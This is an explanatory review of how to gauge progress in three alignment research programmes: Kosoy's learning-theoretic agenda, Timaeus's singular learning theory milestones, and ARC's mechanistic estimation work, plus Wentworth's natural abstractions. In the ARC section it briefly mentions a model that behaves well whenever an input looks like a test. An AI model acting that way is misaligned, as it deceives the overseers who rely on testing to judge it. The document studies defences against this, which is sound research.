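Kosoy's own recent work is mainly about computational limits. In a review of the 2023 article, Kosoy presented a forthcoming paper as a preliminary step towards a language for hypotheses that are rich but take little computation to use. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. For example, it can list everything a car might do next, since the driver's choices are unpredictable. The learner makes a mistake if it omits what happens or includes something the true hypothesis excludes. Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic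 factors, the number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. Standard online learning has no √N case. The theorem assumes realizability, and the learner predicts but doesn't act.

Three papers from 2026 are about predicting a sequence one symbol at a time. Solomonoff induction, the ideal method AIXI relies on, can eventually predict any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. Deep learning runs well and predicts well but lacks strong proven limits on its mistakes. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) presents efficient algorithms with such limits for highly repetitive sequences. An example is the Thue–Morse sequence, which starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly adding a copy of itself with every digit flipped: 0, 01, 0110, 01101001. On such sequences, the number of mistakes is at most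 about the square of the logarithm of the length, or around 400 for a million symbols, up to a constant factor.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) extended the method to sequences with a more flexible kind of repetition, but without a useful limit on the algorithm's memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) then gave an algorithm that needs very little time and memory but covers fewer sequences. Whether this trade-off is unavoidable is an open problem. All three papers deal with sequences that contain no randomness and that the predictor can't influence. They are progress on efficient prediction, but an agent also has to plan in a noisy world that responds to its actions.

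Researchers have worked on other parts of the LTA too. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject, includes Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025), which concerns a flaw in the LTA's answer to Cartesian privilege, and Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (December 2025). In a Newcombian problem, something in the environment predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction. In the original puzzle, a predictor puts a fortune in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box and leave a second one containing a small sum. Kosoy's 2023 article already listed a way to represent such problems among the programme's results, but none of the seven items is specifically about them. Work on them can therefore advance the theory without changing the count.

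### Scoring the list

To score partial results, an estimator could count an item as "restricted" if someone has proved the required kind of guarantee, but only in a narrower setting, and as "open" if researchers have only definitions, conjectures or proposals. The last column of the table divides 100 points among the items by how hard an estimator might expect them to be.

| Subproblem | April 2023 | December 2026 | Difficulty points |
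|---|---|---|---|
| Computational limits | Restricted | Restricted | 30 |
| Traps | Open | Open | 20 |
| Password-guessing games | Open | Open | 5 |
| Nonrealizability | Restricted | Restricted | 10 |
| Value ontology | Restricted | Restricted | 10 |
| Cartesian privilege | Open | Open | 10 |
| Descriptive agent theory | Open | Open | 15 |

Some of these scores are debatable. Value ontology counts as restricted because researchers had already shown that agents can learn to pursue certain goals that go beyond their observations, although nobody has a simple way to specify such goals. Password-guessing games could also count as restricted. Ronca and De Giacomo proved a result for a class of worlds that contains such games, but they assumed that an agent acting at random would probably reach every state. That assumption excludes long passwords, and Kosoy considers it clearly not general enough.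 For traps, one proposal is that an agent starts with actions that people know to be safe and uses them to discover others, but Kosoy describes this as an approach to study and offers no proven guarantee for rich sets of hypotheses. Descriptive agent theory has had a setback. Kosoy had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour essentially determines its goals, but a later note says that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true.

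No item is solved. With half a point for each restricted result, the LTA scores 1.5 out of 7, or 21%, and would have scored the same in April 2023. The theory of nonrealizability is much stronger now, but this doesn't change the score because the item was "restricted" then and still is. Extrapolating from the two scores would leave out this progress and imply that the programme will never finish.

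Weighting by difficulty doesn't help much by itself. With half credit for restricted results, the weighted score is 25%, higher than the unweighted one, because the hardest item has a restricted result. It makes more sense to estimate how much of each item the results cover. For example, an estimator might put coverage at 5% for computational limits, 50% for nonrealizability and 20% for value ontology, which gives 8.5 points out of 100.

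These percentages are guesses, and the measured pace depends heavily on them. If the same estimator puts the 2023 figures at 3%, 20% and 20%, the score rose from 4.9 to 8.5, a gain of 3.6 points. If the estimator instead puts nonrealizability already at 40% in 2023, the gain is 1.6 points, less than half as much.

### How a count can mislead

A programme can also discover new problems. The 2023 article has a candidate for an eighth key problem, guarantees for several interacting agents, which it lists only among the research directions. Infra-Bayesian haggling, the approach Kosoy later considered most promising for such systems, didn't exist when Kosoy wrote the article. If an estimator adds the eighth problem as open, the unweighted score drops from 21% to 19%, even though nobody has lost any knowledge. A longer list can be a sign of progress, because researchers often have to understand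 a subject well before they can see what is missing. So an estimator should measure progress against the original list and record additions separately, as evidence about how much work remains.

Researchers also have good reason to start with the easier cases, as Kosoy did with linear bandits. If the remaining cases are harder, the early pace will overstate later progress. On the other hand, infra-Bayesianism needed years of definitions before it had many theorems, and that kind of work can make later results come faster. You can't tell from a simple count whether progress will slow down or speed up.

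Counting solved subproblems also doesn't show whether the partial solutions fit together. Appel and Kosoy's agent can act in a world it doesn't fully model, but its algorithm is too slow to be practical, while Kosoy's fast algorithms only predict sequences. An alignment proof needs one agent that does everything at once. Kosoy expects that even if the separate directions succeed, researchers will still have to merge them into a unified theory, but the list of subproblems doesn't include that task.

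Publication creates a further problem, because peer review gives outsiders some assurance that a theorem is correct and of interest to specialists, but not that it matters for alignment. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy motivates the theory with cars, emoji suggestions and file compression, and a reviewer can assess the paper entirely on those terms. To judge what it adds to the LTA, someone has to know how it might contribute to a theory of agents, and few people do. In early 2023, Kosoy estimated that only three people in the world fully understood the original series of posts on infra-Bayesianism.

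### Matolcsi's review

David Matolcsi came close to having that knowledge without being committed to the programme. Matolcsi, who has a background in pure mathematics, spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism on a fellowship mentored by Kosoy. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees researchers could prove about infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", but that the theory might plausibly bring them closer to an answer.

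A less technical review by Matolcsi, published at the same time, was mostly critical. Much like a subproblem count, it went through AIXI's defects and assessed infra-Bayesianism on each. Matolcsi wrote that infra-Bayesianism did not yet address the computational problem and that traps would need a completely separate theory. It seemed to be an improvement on nonrealizability, though of uncertain size, and it did best on Newcombian problems. Matolcsi found many definitions and conjectures but very few proofs that infra-Bayesian agents had useful properties AIXI lacked. Matolcsi was not surprised, since about two people had worked on hard problems for a few years, and thought the output was impressive by that standard. But with so few results, newcomers had little reason beyond Kosoy's intuition to choose this framework, so Matolcsi advised them to try their own ideas first.

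The most serious objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, the LTA's answer to Cartesian privilege. In this framework, an agent's values concern which computations the universe runs, and the mathematics didn't allow any computation to have negative value, a restriction Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Matolcsi pointed out that such an agent would agree to create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has some value and the suffering has no negative value. Kosoy had suggested that the available universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up room that the agent could use for something better. Matolcsi didn't find this reassuring and considered the framework a failure.

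One reader of the review objected that infra-Bayesianism solves Newcomb's problem only because its designers put the answer in by hand, by assigning an infinite reward to cases in which the prediction is wrong so that an agent planning for the worst ignores them. Kosoy replied that newer versions don't need this device, and that what infra-Bayesian agents can learn is more important. In some repeated games against a predictor, an ordinary reinforcement learner never settles on the best strategy, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably does if the predictor doesn't react to what the agent would do in situations that can never arise. Kosoy thinks that no learning agent can be expected to succeed without some condition like this.

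Matolcsi hoped that someone would write a follow-up within a year or two, and asked whether it would report better performance guarantees, more answers about agents that are part of their world, and a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. The guarantees are now clearly better, thanks to decision-estimation theory. Kosoy has called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework and now describes the solution as seemingly satisfactory. The problem of traps remains open. Matolcsi's questions are more informative than the seven-item count because they are about what has changed, and because a critic chose them before the results were known.

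### Whether a theory of agents can be finished

Matolcsi also doubted that better theorems would help in time. The first AI able to defeat humanity might be a jumble of rules of thumb, like human minds, and far from any mathematical ideal. Matolcsi compared such an AI to Napoleon, who pursued goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence. A precise theory of ideal agents would hardly have helped the British generals predict his next move. Kosoy answers that real systems approximate ideal agents, so understanding the ideal will still give insight into them. Solving problems on the list can't settle this disagreement, because if Matolcsi is right, the LTA could solve all seven and still not reach a useful goal.

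They also disagree about whether the list could ever be complete. A powerful AI might discover something about the universe that nobody had considered and draw disastrous conclusions from it. Matolcsi doubted that people would ever understand all such possibilities well enough to trust an AI that maximises a fixed set of values, and would prefer one that reports its discovery and lets people decide. Kosoy hopes to prove guarantees that cover every situation, so that nobody has to think of each one in advance. Regret bounds already work a little like this, since they hold in every environment consistent with a hypothesis, including ones nobody has imagined. But they hold only if one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the real world, and mathematics alone can't establish that.

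Kosoy's plan defines completion loosely, as "fairly good solutions" to the five problems and "maybe to other problems that will crystallize in the process". Kosoy judges a theory by whether it is rich, explains things, fits with other knowledge and proves useful, and doesn't expect a watertight proof that its philosophical basis is correct. This is a reasonable standard for a science, but it may be too low if Kosoy is right to argue that an AI with any aspect of agency that people don't understand will probably be unaligned. In that case, the seven items are a minimum.

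### Kosoy's own assessment

In 2023 Kosoy judged that progress relative to the hours people had put in was "pretty good so far", although most of the work remained. Matolcsi took a similar view of what two people had achieved. But a programme can make good progress per hour and still be far too slow. If the remaining work takes 200 researcher-years, two people need a century. Kosoy was aware of this and planned to recruit more researchers, arguing that many of the open problems were ready for people to work on in parallel.

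Kosoy's later review of the article listed new results on several fronts but didn't revise the verdict on pace. It called the problem of finding a rich but efficient language for hypotheses "still very much open". The papers on decision-estimation theory, ambiguous learning and sequence prediction came out after the review. They strengthen the case that the programme can keep producing theorems, and two of the three lines of work address the item with the most difficulty points in the table. But none of the papers gives an efficient agent that can learn and act in a world with traps.

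## Checking announced milestones: singular learning theory

The LTA has a list of problems to count. Timaeus, the organisation that applies singular learning theory (SLT) to alignment, instead announced research goals, some with dates, and later reported its progress. An estimator can compare each goal with what happened. This only helps if the goal could have failed, and judging that requires knowing roughly what the theory predicts.

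### Loss against complexity

A trained network is one setting of millions or billions of internal numbers, its parameters. SLT describes which settings a Bayesian learner would favour if it treated each one as a hypothesis. Any good solution has a region of similar settings around it, and the learner gives that region a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Watanabe's central result is that, for a large number of data points n,

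F ≈ nL + λ log n.

L is the solution's loss, or average error per data point, and λ is its learning coefficient, an effective measure of complexity. The logarithm is natural. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the full formula, which includes smaller terms that matter less as n grows.

The coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the data fix the parameters. The volume of parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Halving ε therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, which is 32 if λ is 5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that a small λ means more of the nearby settings do almost equally well.

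In classical statistics, the data determine all d parameters, and λ is d/2. In neural networks λ is usually much lower, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, u and v, and a loss of (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only the sum, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

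Now compare a simple solution with a complex one whose loss is lower by 0.01 and whose λ is higher by 5. The complex solution has the lower free energy only if

0.01n > 5 log n.

With 1,000 data points, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 35, so the learner strongly prefers the simple solution. With 10,000, the figures are 100 and 46, so it prefers the complex one. The preference switches at about 4,200 data points.

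Timaeus and its collaborators found something similar in small transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots. The networks had to continue a series of points that followed a linear rule. When the training data contained an intermediate number of rules, the networks first learned a general method that works for any rule, then switched to memorising the rules they had seen, which gives a lower loss on those rules. The memorising solution's λ grew with the number of rules, and with enough rules the networks never switched. This is the trade-off in the formula, if training time plays the role of n.

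### Measuring the coefficient in a real network

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a large network. Researchers instead estimate a local learning coefficient, which describes only the region around the trained setting. They start from the trained network and repeatedly change all its parameters a little, following the slope of the loss downhill, adding random noise and pulling the parameters back towards where they started. The estimate is

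λ ≈ nβ × (average loss along the way − loss of the trained network),

where β controls how strongly the process favours low loss. If most directions are steep, the noise pushes the loss up a lot and the estimate is high. If many directions are flat, it is low. The researchers have to choose β and the strength of the pull, and the answer can depend on both.

In early 2025 Timaeus reported that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements even for large models. This limits the compute needed, since one might expect a model with a thousand times more parameters to need far more samples. But consistency between runs doesn't show that the estimates measure the right thing.

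### What Timaeus set out to learn

When Timaeus announced itself in October 2023, its main idea was that networks acquire important structures in phase transitions, which are reorganisations like the freezing of water. If researchers could detect and understand these transitions, they might build tests that stop dangerous capabilities or values from developing. The founders wrote that the strongest criticism they knew of was that nobody had shown how common such transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment, and they made finding out a top priority. They also planned to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as they expected.

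Four months later, Timaeus listed two main uncertainties. One was whether SLT is useful in deep learning at all, meaning whether researchers could estimate its quantities at sufficient scale and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The other was the question about phase transitions. Timaeus also aimed to analyse the language model GPT-2 by the end of 2024, and to have "some idea" by mid-year whether SLT could lead to automated discovery of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. Two other projects, expected to take several years, were meant to lead to tools for detecting abnormal behaviour and to a better theory of goal-directedness and power-seeking.

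Only some of these milestones could clearly fail. Anyone can check whether a GPT-2 study appeared by December 2024, but a team that works on circuit discovery for six months will almost certainly have some idea whether it is feasible.

### What happened to the goals

By February 2024 the team could estimate λ accurately in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but these were deep linear networks, a simplified kind. In a language model with 3 million parameters and a regression model with 50,000, the team found changes in structure that the loss curve didn't reveal. These changes weren't necessarily fast, so the team stopped calling them phase transitions and borrowed the term "developmental stages" from biology. It didn't predict that all structure forms in such stages, but it now expected that enough of the important structure does to make the approach worthwhile.

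A year later Timaeus said it had validated SLT within deep learning and scaled its methods to billions of parameters. The evidence for the first claim came from small models. Besides the regression experiments, researchers had tracked λ separately for each attention head (a component that moves information between words) and saw heads specialise in tasks such as matching brackets or handling code. Timaeus said these results didn't establish whether the methods would work on the largest models or improve safety.

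The second claim is correct about model size. Ji and colleagues list applications to public language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. A reward model scores another model's answers, and reinforcement learning then uses those scores to train the other model to give better answers. The reward model study is therefore the closest of these to how companies train chatbots.

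It is less certain that the measurements mean what they should according to the theory. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this on Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters. They removed or altered its 144 components to find which ones handle nested brackets, then compared the effects with the geometric measurements. The standard sampling method moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it wasn't measuring the area around the trained network. Pulling the parameters back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this made the data almost irrelevant to the result.

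They got better results with a method that stayed close to the trained network. At the end of training, removing components with a higher λ generally had a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On brackets in natural text, where they hadn't identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. The loss near the trained network was so close to a parabola that an older measure of curvature, the Fisher information, gave almost the same answer as the full calculation.

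This evidence comes from one model and mostly one artificial task. The standard sampler may also measure something useful, since its estimates followed the model's growing ability to locate the latest unmatched bracket, which none of the local measures did. But a developer who wants to rely on λ in a large model would need to know what the estimates measure.

Most of the newer work uses susceptibilities, which measure how a part of the network would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards a given example. Timaeus had promised a paper on them for about April 2025, and Baker and colleagues published one that year. In January 2026, *Towards Spectroscopy* described the earlier results as covering "very small language models". It then grouped pieces of text by their susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet report that half of the groups found in a 14-million-parameter model matched features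 that another interpretability method had found in a 70-million-parameter model.

The table also includes goals that Timaeus set in early 2025.

| Goal | Set | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how common phase transitions are | October 2023 | Evidence of developmental stages, often slow, in small models | Replaced |
| Raise $1 million to $5 million | October 2023 | About $2.5 million for 2025 | Met in amount |
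| Estimate λ at sufficient scale | February 2024 | Estimates for models with billions of parameters, of uncertain meaning | Partly met |
| Test SLT's predictions in realistic models | February 2024 | Support mainly from models with 3 million parameters or fewer | Partly met |
| Analyse GPT-2 by the end of 2024 | February 2024 | Methods run on larger models | Replaced |
| Judge automated circuit discovery by mid-2024 | February 2024 | New methods still expected in 2025, then early results in small models | Partly met, late |
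| Develop tools for detecting abnormal behaviour | February 2024 | Work on susceptibilities | Replaced |
| Explain goal-directedness and power-seeking | February 2024 | Planned theorems about simpler learning machines | Replaced by a narrower aim |
| Publish on susceptibilities around April 2025 | Early 2025 | Paper by Baker and colleagues in 2025 | Met |
| Reach tens of billions of parameters in 2025 | Early 2025 | 9 billion is the largest that Ji and colleagues list | Apparently not met |
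| Show safety gains on frontier models within 6 to 12 months | Early 2025 | No known change to a frontier model | Apparently not met |

The two goals met outright are raising money and publishing a paper on a method already in development. The goals that would matter most to an AI company are at the bottom of the table. An estimator who weighted every row equally would count a successful fundraising round as much as making a frontier model safer.

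"Replaced" also covers different kinds of change. Moving from GPT-2 to bigger models was an improvement. Moving from phase transitions to developmental stages was a reasonable response to evidence, but it made the original idea harder to refute, because nearly any learning process has stages of some kind. Before treating the new goal as a success, an estimator should ask what result would have counted against it.

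### Allowing for the team's growth

Timaeus had six people by February 2024 and eight by early 2025, twice as many as at its founding. Its 2025 budget was roughly 17 times its starting budget. Estimates of its productivity therefore depend heavily on whether input is measured in staff or dollars. If output had doubled, output per person would be unchanged, but output per dollar would have fallen by almost 90%.

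Headcount is a better measure than funding here. In early 2024 the team was working for well below the usual pay in AI safety and needed more computing power, so some of the new money would have gone to salaries and computing for the same people. But headcount also leaves out a good deal, because Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne did much of the research, and two of the papers in the first progress report were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus began.

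An average of six people working for the first fifteen months put in about 7.5 person-years. A team of eight to twelve would put in at least that much in 2025 alone. An estimator should therefore expect 2025 to produce as much as the whole earlier period even if nobody worked faster, and count only output beyond that as a higher pace. The table shows no such excess, although it is a crude measure of output.

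Model size shows a different pattern. Within about a year of the 3-million-parameter study, the team was measuring models with billions of parameters, an increase of at least several hundredfold that doubling the staff can't explain. Timaeus attributes it to better sampling, better use of memory and ideas borrowed from methods for training networks. These were one-time engineering fixes. Since then the largest published model has reached only 9 billion parameters, so extrapolating from the first year would have badly overestimated growth in the second.

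This accounting gets harder from June 2026, because an estimator would need to know how many of Resolution's staff work on SLT before comparing their output with the old team's.

### Does a Bayesian theory apply to real training?

The free energy formula describes a learner that considers every possible setting at once. Real training begins at one random setting and moves downhill in small steps. There may be no downhill path from that starting point to the region with the lowest free energy. If so, SLT could predict the wrong solution for a company's training run even if its mathematics is sound.

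Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis, not a theorem, though they cite earlier theoretical and experimental support. One reply to the objection is that the local coefficient describes the point where training ended, however it got there. That reply supports using SLT to inspect a finished model, but it does less to support using SLT to predict or steer training, which is Timaeus's ultimate goal.

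*Patterning* is a more direct reply, since Wang and Murfet used the theory to choose training data and then trained networks in the ordinary way. In the first experiment, they used susceptibilities to find the words in the training data most closely tied to the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a phrase it has already seen in the same text. They then trained 16 models with 3 million parameters each, giving those words zero, normal, double or quadruple weight. The circuit hardly formed when the words had zero weight, and it formed sooner when they had extra weight. The models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads, where the normal ones had one or two.

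This shows that the method found the right words, but it's weak evidence for the Bayesian part of the theory, because a model should be worse at repeating phrases if its training ignores the words that teach it to do so.

The second experiment is more convincing. Networks had to judge whether a string of parentheses was correctly formed. They could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, because the training data left out every string on which the two rules disagree. Both solutions therefore had the same loss, and SLT predicts that training will favour the one with the lower λ.

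Wang and Murfet added training examples meant to raise the complexity, λ, of either the nesting rule or the counting rule, with both rules giving the same answer on every added example. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on strings left out of training, where a network that checks nesting scores 1 and one that only counts scores 0. The average score was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the examples meant to make the nesting rule more complex, and all 100 networks learned to count. It rose to 0.497 with the examples meant to make the counting rule more complex.

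The theory thus predicted the direction of both changes under ordinary training. But the second set of examples, which was supposed to raise λ for counting, instead lowered it for both solutions, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest this happened because their method assumes very small changes to the data and these were too large. This hardly matters for a toy task, since the networks still changed in the intended direction, but it would matter a lot for a frontier model, because a developer who gets the desired effect for an unexpected reason can't be confident of getting it again.

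### Whether any of this has made a deployed model safer

In early 2025, Timaeus expected to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. It was working with the UK's AI Security Institute on ways to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising answers or by generalising, and to find out how far someone stealing a model could compress it.

There is no sign that SLT has changed how a company makes a deployed model safe. A year later, the experiments on steering what a network learns still used 3-million-parameter models and parentheses tasks. The strongest evidence is that Resolution's founders, who include Murfet and would be likely to know of any exception, concede that no theory nonprofit has had that kind of effect.

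Timaeus could fairly answer that it had to check the science first, then scale the methods, then apply them. But because the work has to happen in that order, early milestones are weak evidence of how long the rest will take. A team might complete the first two stages in fifteen months and need twenty years for the third.

### A numerical test: matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) measures its progress in a way that makes failure easier to see. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on many random inputs and counting the catastrophes won't work if they happen once in 10^18 inputs, because a sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none.

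ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a model's workings could help estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three chances, and multiplying them gives 10^−18. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network. Such an estimate can't rely on the assumption that the network will behave on untried inputs as it did on tried ones. This restriction is meant to deal with a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test.

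A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives the example of guessing, without any analysis, that a model choosing among ten numbers is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore requires a mechanistic method to be at least as accurate as random sampling for about the same amount of computing, a standard called the matching sampling principle. Taking 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, this is 10,000 runs of the model and an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance.

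The method may use an explanation of the network as a hint, but the hint could contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, using a hint no longer than roughly the size of the network. The principle is a conjecture that such a method always exists.

In 2026 ARC's researchers met the standard for wide networks with random parameters, as networks have before training. Their method, cumulant propagation, calculates averages, correlations and more complicated statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth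 of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because the researchers hadn't tried to make the code fast.

The same standard also shows where the method fails. The technical paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), leaves very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. In June ARC launched a public contest to improve on its results. Any method was allowed, but ARC strongly expected the best one to be mechanistic. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the most successful entries were mostly variations of sampling. One contestant's survey of the published entries, *A technique census of Phase 1*, reports that the gain from a version of ARC's method fell from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32.

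The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep, to give methods like ARC's a better chance. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a cumulant-propagation entry that stood at about tenth place in that round. This change to the networks made the test easier for ARC's approach, much as Timaeus's change of terms made its original idea easier to defend. But the contest rules give both sets of dimensions, so anyone can run a method on both and see how much easier the test became.

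A precise conjecture can also turn out to be false. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its standard still relies partly on its researchers' judgement. They hoped to fix this by proving that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by a small but measurable margin. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this stronger conjecture is very likely false. ARC had spent about a person-year on it and found methods with the required margin for several problems before an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture. Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the original principle, which the counterexample doesn't affect. A list of milestones kept until November would have included the solved problems but given no sign that the stronger conjecture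 was probably false.

The score has three features that Timaeus's milestones lack: a fixed baseline to beat, a measure of each gain and a clear sign of where the gains stop. But it covers only part of what ARC needs. An ARC researcher, giving a personal view in June, listed five ingredients of the full plan, one of them optional, and estimators of this kind are the first. ARC had spent very little time on real-world inputs or on deciding what behaviour to aim for, and it didn't have one fully understood, non-trivial example of how to use the structure that training creates. So even if ARC beat sampling on every random network, it could still be far from a method that works on trained ones.

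SLT could have its own measure of progress. Ji and colleagues' correlations are a start, since another team can repeat the measurements on a larger model and see whether the correlation of 0.16 rises. Timaeus's former staff could also predict what share of 100 networks will learn each rule after a change in the training data, then compare their error with that of a simpler forecast that doesn't use λ. If SLT's forecasts kept beating the simpler ones as the models grew from 3 million parameters to 3 billion, that would be much better evidence of progress than another paper published on schedule.

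## Using researchers' own assessments: natural abstractions

Wentworth and Lorell's research on natural abstractions has no list of subproblems like Kosoy's and few dated milestones like Timaeus's. But at the end of each year since 2021, Wentworth has published a post about how the work is going and what he expects to happen. One reader of the 2022 post wrote that the field had "sorely" lacked such annual reflection. Checking Wentworth's earlier expectations against what happened next is safer than simply accepting his view of how far along the programme is, but it requires some understanding of the programme's main result.

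### Natural latents

Two minds can make exactly the same predictions using different concepts. For example, an AI might predict a forest perfectly without thinking in terms of trees. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one mind's concept must still translate into another's.

A latent variable is something a mind uses in its model of the world but doesn't observe directly. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias is a latent variable with two useful properties. Anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the second batch of flips by looking at the first. And either batch alone is enough to work it out, to within about 1.6 percentage points if the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell call these properties mediation and redundancy, and they call a variable that has both a natural latent. If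 X₁ and X₂ are the two batches and Λ is the latent variable, the conditions are

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits (one fair coin flip is one bit), and ε is a small allowance for error. Mediation can also hold approximately.

Many variables have only one of the two properties. Either batch will usually show whether the coin favours heads, but knowing this doesn't make the batches independent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too. The complete record of the first batch does make them independent, because someone who has it learns nothing more from that batch, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second.

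The central theorem is that any variable with redundancy follows from any variable with mediation. The mediating variable is the only route by which information can get from one part to the other, so whatever both parts reveal must have passed through it. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the two terms on the right are the errors in the two conditions. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Λ′ is whether the first batch has more heads than tails, and the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Λ′, because the answer is in real doubt only if the coin is within about 3 points of fair. The bias mediates exactly, so someone who knows it can be uncertain about Λ′ by at most about 0.12 bits.

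Suppose a person's concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and an AI makes the same predictions about those parts. If the AI's own variables account for everything that connects the parts, they determine the person's concept, however alien they are otherwise. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. An AI could use the whole of either part as its latent variable, because each part trivially mediates between the two. To translate in both cases, a concept must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

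This was an advance on Wentworth's earlier mathematics. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), he explains that the new framework works for finite systems and tolerates approximation, while the old one did not. But natural latents don't always exist. For example, if each batch were a single flip, neither flip would reveal much about the bias. The theorem also assumes that both minds agree on how to divide the world into parts, and it doesn't show where in a neural network to look for a concept. Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument for why different minds would choose these concepts. They argue that a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited room for information will tend to use it. They describe their conditions as "a first step".

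### Five years of plans

The series began with *The Plan* in late 2021 and continued with *The Plan − 2022 Update*, the 2023 version, a December 2024 update and *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

| Year | Progress | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | A couple of years of work on abstraction, with most basic questions about agents still open | Better than even odds that the plan works in time; median for dangerous AI 10 to 15 years away; a workable paradigm in about 5 years |
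| 2022 | Theory considerably faster than expected, practice mildly slower | About 7 years of work left; slightly more optimistic |
| 2023 | Natural latents | Plan restated, without new odds |
| 2024 | More theory; a failed attempt to build an image editor | Odds of a good outcome "definitely below 50%"; hope of a field-wide paradigm largely gone; productivity has to rise 3 to 4 times |
| 2025 | Further work on natural latents, then a search for the next "foothold" | No odds or dates |

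Wentworth had not published a 2026 edition by early December. This means little, since the last three came out between 29 and 31 December.

The odds in the table are hard to compare. In 2021 Wentworth estimated the chance that his plan would work before AI killed everyone. In 2024 he gave his probability of "a good outcome", which could also come about in other ways. The figures are also imprecise. A change from "better than even" to "below 50%" could be a fall from 51% to 49% or from 80% to 10%. The posts clearly show that he became more pessimistic, but not by how much.

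### Checking the forecasts

Wentworth's most definite forecast in the 2021 post was that he would have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions, ready to demonstrate, in the first half of 2022. He expected engineers to apply them to interpretability while he moved on to other things. A year later he reported that this "basically didn't happen". He and a colleague had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A more limited version worked quite well on a small image network. Wentworth had spent most of the time on other things, including training new researchers and going to nearly every conference and workshop that invited him.

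In 2022 he also gave a 40% chance that within one to two years alignment researchers would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He expected this work to grow into a paradigm, an agreed set of questions and tools. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up on such a shift. This miss is only weak evidence against his judgement, because 40% forecasts should fail more often than not.

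Wentworth's five-year forecast from 2021 ends this month. He had hoped that the field would have a paradigm by now, or at least that he would have a workable one himself. His 2025 update lists some good questions. For example, natural latents might identify temperature and pressure as the variables that matter in a gas, but they don't provide the law that relates them. They show what information a high-level description needs but not what form the description should take, and Wentworth would like to know why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to flow charts, consist of boxes and wires. He also has no general way to generate a realistic small-scale state from a high-level description. But he wrote that he didn't yet know what the next foothold would look like, so by his own definition he had at best part of a paradigm, with some of the questions and few of the tools.

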